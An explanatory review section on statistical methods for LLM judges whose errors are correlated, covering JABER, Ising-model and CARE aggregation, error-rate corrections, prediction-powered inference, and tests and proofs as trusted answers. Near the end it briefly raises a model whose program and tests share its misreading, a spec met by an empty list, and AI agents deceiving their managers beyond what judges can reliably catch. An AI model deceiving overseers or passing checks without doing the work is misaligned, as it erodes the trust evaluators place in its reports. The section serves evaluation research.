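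A reply in the same discussion describes a tool that might help by showing human researchers which assumptions and datasets several AI-run studies share. A problem with one dataset would then immediately cast doubt on every study that used it. Its developer had built prototypes but had not yet found a version worth using.

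## Statistical methods for judgements that share a bias

Some statistical methods estimate the right answer and the evaluators' shared bias together. They therefore give less weight to repeated agreement, much as a reader might discount several studies that rely on the same dataset. *JABER*, by Yang, Liwang and colleagues, does this while a developer is still deciding whether to pay for another check.

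### Three checks with the same weakness

Suppose each label in a batch has a 70% chance of being right. A check passes 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, except on the 20% of items affected by a shared bias, where it passes 90% of wrong labels too. The table tracks 1,000 labels through repeated checks, keeping only those that pass every time.

| Passes | Right | Wrong, no bias | Wrong, with bias | Share right | Estimate if checks were independent |
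|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 240 | 60 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 630 | 24 | 54 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 567 | 2 | 49 | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 510 | 0 | 44 | 92.1% | 99.0% |

The method behind the last column uses the correct average rate at which wrong labels pass the check, 26%, but treats each pass as independent evidence. It predicts that about five wrong labels will survive three checks, but 44 do. The first check removes most of the wrong labels it can detect. Biased wrong labels pass at the same rate as right ones, so further checks can't raise the share of right labels among those that pass above 92.1%.

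One check without the bias would help much more. If it also passed 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, labels that passed the first three checks and this one would be right 99.1% of the time.

These figures depend on knowing how common the bias is. If it affected half the items, the limit would be 82.4%.

### How JABER chooses the next step

*JABER* keeps a probability for every combination of right or wrong label and active or inactive bias. With one possible bias, that makes four probabilities. After each verdict it updates them all, using this formula:

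chance that a verdict supports the label = σ(±w + bias shift)

Here w is the strength of the check, with a plus sign for a right label and a minus sign for a wrong one, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A w of 2.2 gives the example's pass rates of 90% for right labels and 10% for wrong ones. A shift of 4.4 raises the 10% to 90%, but it also raises the pass rate of right labels to 99.9%, which the simpler example left out. If a biased wrong label keeps passing nine checks in ten, JABER's confidence in it settles at 90.3%, because a right label that the bias also favoured would almost never fail.

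At each step JABER can choose one of four actions:

- Accept the current label and stop.
- Inspect it again, by asking another person or model whether it is right.
- Relabel the item, which means getting a new label and switching to it if the two disagree.
- Arbitrate, which means paying for a more reliable final verdict.

JABER can also leave the item unresolved for a fixed penalty. The developer sets the cost of each action and the penalty for a wrong final label. JABER then finds the action with the lowest expected cost by working backwards from the last step the budget allows.

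Modelling the bias can change that choice. Suppose a wrong final label costs as much as 80 inspections, and arbitration costs as much as four and is right 98% of the time. Arbitration then has an expected cost of 4 + 0.02 × 80 = 5.6 inspections. Accepting a label with a 92.1% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.079 × 80 ≈ 6.3 inspections, so the developer should arbitrate. A developer who believed the 99.0% estimate would put the expected cost of accepting at 0.8 inspections and accept the label.

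The label and the bias need a joint probability, because separate probabilities don't show whether another inspection would help. For example, there may be a 50% chance that the label is right and a 50% chance that the bias is present. If the likely explanations are "right, no bias" and "wrong, with bias", the label will probably pass another inspection either way, so relabelling is better. If they are "right, with bias" and "wrong, no bias", an inspection can tell them apart.

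### JABER in simulations and with real models

In the simulations, the researchers generated verdicts from JABER's own equations and gave it the correct settings. Across 25 combinations of bias strengths, JABER's expected cost was 0.6% to 13.2% lower than that of a version that kept separate probabilities for the label and the bias, with an average reduction of 4.65%. Planning several steps ahead instead of one cut expected cost by 10.05% when mistakes carried a high penalty and by 3.40% when the penalty was lower.

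JABER minimises cost, so it doesn't always make fewer mistakes than a method that treats checks as independent. In one simulation with two biases and labels that started with a 50% chance of being right, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases when the penalty for mistakes was high, compared with 15.2% for the independent method. When the penalty was lower, JABER accepted more wrong labels (26.4% against 22.1%), because extra checks would have added more to the total cost than they saved by preventing mistakes.

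The advantage over separate probabilities remained when the researchers generated verdicts from differently shaped probability curves. But that test doesn't show what happens if a developer is wrong about how common the bias is.

The main test with real models used 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The researchers gave 32 claims the right initial label and eight the wrong one. To create a shared bias, they wrote a background account for each claim that could be misleading. The models that inspected and relabelled the claims saw this account, while the arbitrating model, DeepSeek, searched for evidence without it.

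One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The initial label, "refuted", was correct, but the background account wrongly gave the date as September 22. An inspection and a relabelling both relied on that account, and JABER switched to the wrong label with 75.6% confidence. Its estimate of the probability of a shared bias had also risen, so it requested arbitration, which restored the correct label.

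| Method | Wrong final labels out of 40 | Average fee per claim, in thousandths of a yuan |
|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| JABER's calculations, with the order of checks fixed in advance | 0 | 0.88 |
| Separate probabilities for label and bias | 0 | 0.91 |
| Planning one step ahead | 0 | 1.07 |
| Treating checks as independent | 1 | 0.58 |
| Always relabelling | 1 | 0.67 |

This is weak evidence that JABER is more accurate, since a difference of one error in 40 could easily be chance. JABER cost less than the version with separate probabilities because it made 36 inspections instead of 58, but a fixed order of checks did equally well. With smaller penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER instead cost 19% more than the version with separate probabilities.

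Repeating a check can add little information about whether the first answer was right. On a deliberately difficult part of LLMBar, a benchmark that compares model judges with human preferences, follow-up checks supported 68.8% of right first answers and 68.5% of wrong ones. Accepting the first answer was cheaper than paying for more checks.

JABER can also make poor decisions when it underestimates the accuracy of a useful source. In one test on health questions, it estimated that new labels would be right 72.7% of the time and left every item unresolved. The new labels were actually right 80% of the time, so always relabelling would have cost less when new labels were cheap.

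### Combining votes that depend on each other

JABER is a method for choosing which verdicts to collect. Other methods estimate how much each vote in a fixed set adds.

Suppose judges A and B call a comment toxic and judge C calls it harmless. A and B are each right 80% of the time, and C is right 85% of the time. Toxic and harmless comments are equally common. If the judges make errors independently, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 × 4 × (0.15 / 0.85), or 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. If B always copies A, B's vote adds no information and the probability falls to 41%, so the best answer changes from toxic to harmless even though the votes and the judges' accuracies are the same.

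Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, handle partial copying of this kind with a model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. For each possible right answer, the probability of a set of votes is:

P(votes) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Each h describes one judge's tendency to vote yes, and each W describes how strongly a pair of judges tend to vote yes together. The second sum counts each pair once. If every W is zero, this reduces to ordinary weighted voting, which treats judges as independent.

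In a simpler version, where W is the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights allow for the overlap. In the fuller version, W can depend on the right answer, so the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence. Suppose judges vote almost unanimously on toxic comments, usually but not always for "toxic", and are more divided on harmless ones. A near-unanimous vote for "harmless" could then mean that the comment is toxic. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases, as the number of judges grows, the best rule's error rate falls to zero but that of a method that assumes independence does not.

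Neither version needs correct labels. Like the Dawid–Skene method, both alternate between estimating the answers and fitting the model to them. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, gave these accuracies:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Same W for both answers | Different W for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
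| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The gains are large for a method that uses no labels, but the main results don't include the best single judge, which beats a panel on some tasks. The fuller version also has many values to estimate. Six judges form 15 pairs, so it needs 15 values of W for each answer, which it estimated from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task.

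In a later poster with more judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains of 6 to 10 points over weighted voting. The simpler version did slightly better on summaries. Dependence was usually stronger between models from the same company, but on summaries, two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than the average pair of models from different companies.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the causes of shared errors more directly. They assume that a few hidden factors influence many judges. One factor is the true quality of an answer, and the others are biases, such as a preference for longer answers. They analyse how the judges' scores vary together, separate links between particular judges from the effects of the hidden factors, and score each answer on the factor they identify as quality.

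The difficult step is deciding which factor is quality. By default, CARE's version for numerical scores picks the factor with the strongest influence across the judges. If length sways them more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality and discard the real quality as a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to choose the factor that affects all the judges most evenly, but a preference for length that all the judges share would also meet this criterion. The other is to check the factors against a small set of answers that people have rated.

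CARE combined the scores of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. It had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where simple averaging already did much better than the vote. Relative to the best alternative on each dataset, CARE reduced error by 2.7% to 24.8%.

One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the other six datasets, which involved choosing a category or a preference. But the better version varied between datasets. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, well below the 62.6% of a majority vote. Without labels, a developer might not know which version to choose.

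CARE also reduced the effect of some known biases. Adding a fake citation to answers moved CARE's combined scores by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for simple averaging.

Votes alone can't reveal every shared error. If every judge consistently mistakes fluent summaries for accurate ones, the votes look the same as they would if the fluent summaries were accurate. To tell the difference, a developer needs some answers from another source.

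### Correcting a judge's score with trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels can show how often a judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these error rates to correct a judge's estimate of a model's accuracy. The correction formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

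Let θ be the model's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones. The answers it accepts are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

share accepted = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

share accepted = θ × (q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

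Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The judge accepts 540 of the right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so it reports an accuracy of 66%. The formula recovers the true accuracy, (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same judge reports 84%. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 18 points, while the real gap is 30. The judge overrates models below 75% accuracy and underrates those above.

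The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. Suppose the developer measures the error rates on 100 right and 100 wrong answers and has unlimited verdicts from the judge. The first model's corrected score then has a 95% margin of error of about ±8.4 points. If people graded 200 random answers from that model instead, the margin would be ±6.8 points, so using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

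A judge that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right at least 85.4% of the time before this correction can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, makes better use of the trusted labels. It starts with the accuracy those labels show, then adjusts it if the judge accepts a different share of answers in the full set than in the labelled sample. With the best adjustment and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of trusted labels needed falls to:

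labels needed with the judge = labels needed without it × (1 − φ²)

Here φ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. For the judge and the first model above, φ² is 0.385, so 615 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 1,000 trusted labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that even with the best method, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. The older formula saves none in this case, because it requires φ² to be above one half, which such a judge can't reach. This limit matters most to a developer whose new model is better than any available judge.

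### When error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the trusted sample as on the answers being evaluated. The share of correct answers can differ between the two, which is an advantage over prediction-powered inference. But a judge that shares mistakes with some models will accept wrong answers from them more often than from others, so its error rates depend on the model.

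Suppose the developer measures the 90% and 70% on an old model, then tests a new one whose wrong answers are more convincing to the judge. The judge still accepts 90% of right answers but now rejects only 50% of wrong ones. If the new model is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 74% of its answers, and the outdated correction lowers that only to 73.3%, which removes almost none of the error.

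The corrected estimate can be worse than the uncorrected one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, under each estimate.

| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
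| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the judges' mistake larger, and the 95% intervals still excluded zero. With separate error rates, the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated the difference.

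Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. Its value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means the verdict carries no information. Fiedler recommends measuring this value for each model before trusting a comparison. Doing so removes much of the benefit of reusing one set of labels, and similar values don't guarantee a sound comparison. On maths questions, the values for the two models were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between models that were almost equally accurate.

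If a known feature such as answer length changes the error rates, a developer can correct the results for short and long answers separately and then combine them, as Lee and colleagues suggest in a conference poster. Each group needs its own trusted labels.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address the problem of having few labels. They estimate the judge's error rates together with the model's failure rate, letting the error rates vary only within a plausible range instead of fixing them at their measured values. If people find 20 failures and the judge catches 16 of them, the range for its detection rate is about 67% to 87%. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

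This reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with other methods that use one set of error rates. A version that sets separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to roughly 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The estimates are somewhat biased when the true rate falls outside the range, which should happen fairly often because the ranges are 75% intervals.

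### When the trusted labels share the bias

All these corrections treat the trusted labels as the truth. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Both the judge and the human experts accept the same 100 wrong answers because they are convincing, but make no other mistakes. The judge matches the experts' labels perfectly, so the correction leaves the model's score at 70% when the truth is 60%. More labels from the same experts would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Bounding the error rates doesn't help either, because the bounds come from the same labels.

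Labels from models make this more likely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 code-quality cases, but human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

### Tests and proofs as trusted answers

Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A developer can run a program and compare its output with the required result. In mathematics, a person or model can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies that every step follows from the rules. A confident tone or a fake citation doesn't affect either check, so both can expose errors that people and model judges share.

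Tests cover only the inputs someone chose. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. Running more tests helps with rare failures, but not if the people who write them all forget the same case, such as an empty file. If one model writes both the program and its tests, it may misread the instructions the same way twice, and the program will then pass despite the mistake.

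A proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that a program meets the requirement as written. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but the formal requirement says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. People and models still have to judge whether a formal requirement matches what the developer wants, and both can overlook the same omission.

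An automated check can still be biased. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that scored answers for qualities such as readability and factuality. Such a program applies its rule consistently, including any bias in the rule, so the researchers treated the programs as biased judges. When they added eight of the programs to a panel of models, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than a majority vote's.

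No such test can settle whether an AI agent deceived its manager or whether a safety argument is convincing. A developer could measure a judge's error rates on code, where tests supply the answers, and use them to correct its verdicts on deception. But the judges in Fiedler's experiment had very different error rates for two models answering the same biology questions, so rates measured on code could be badly wrong for deception.
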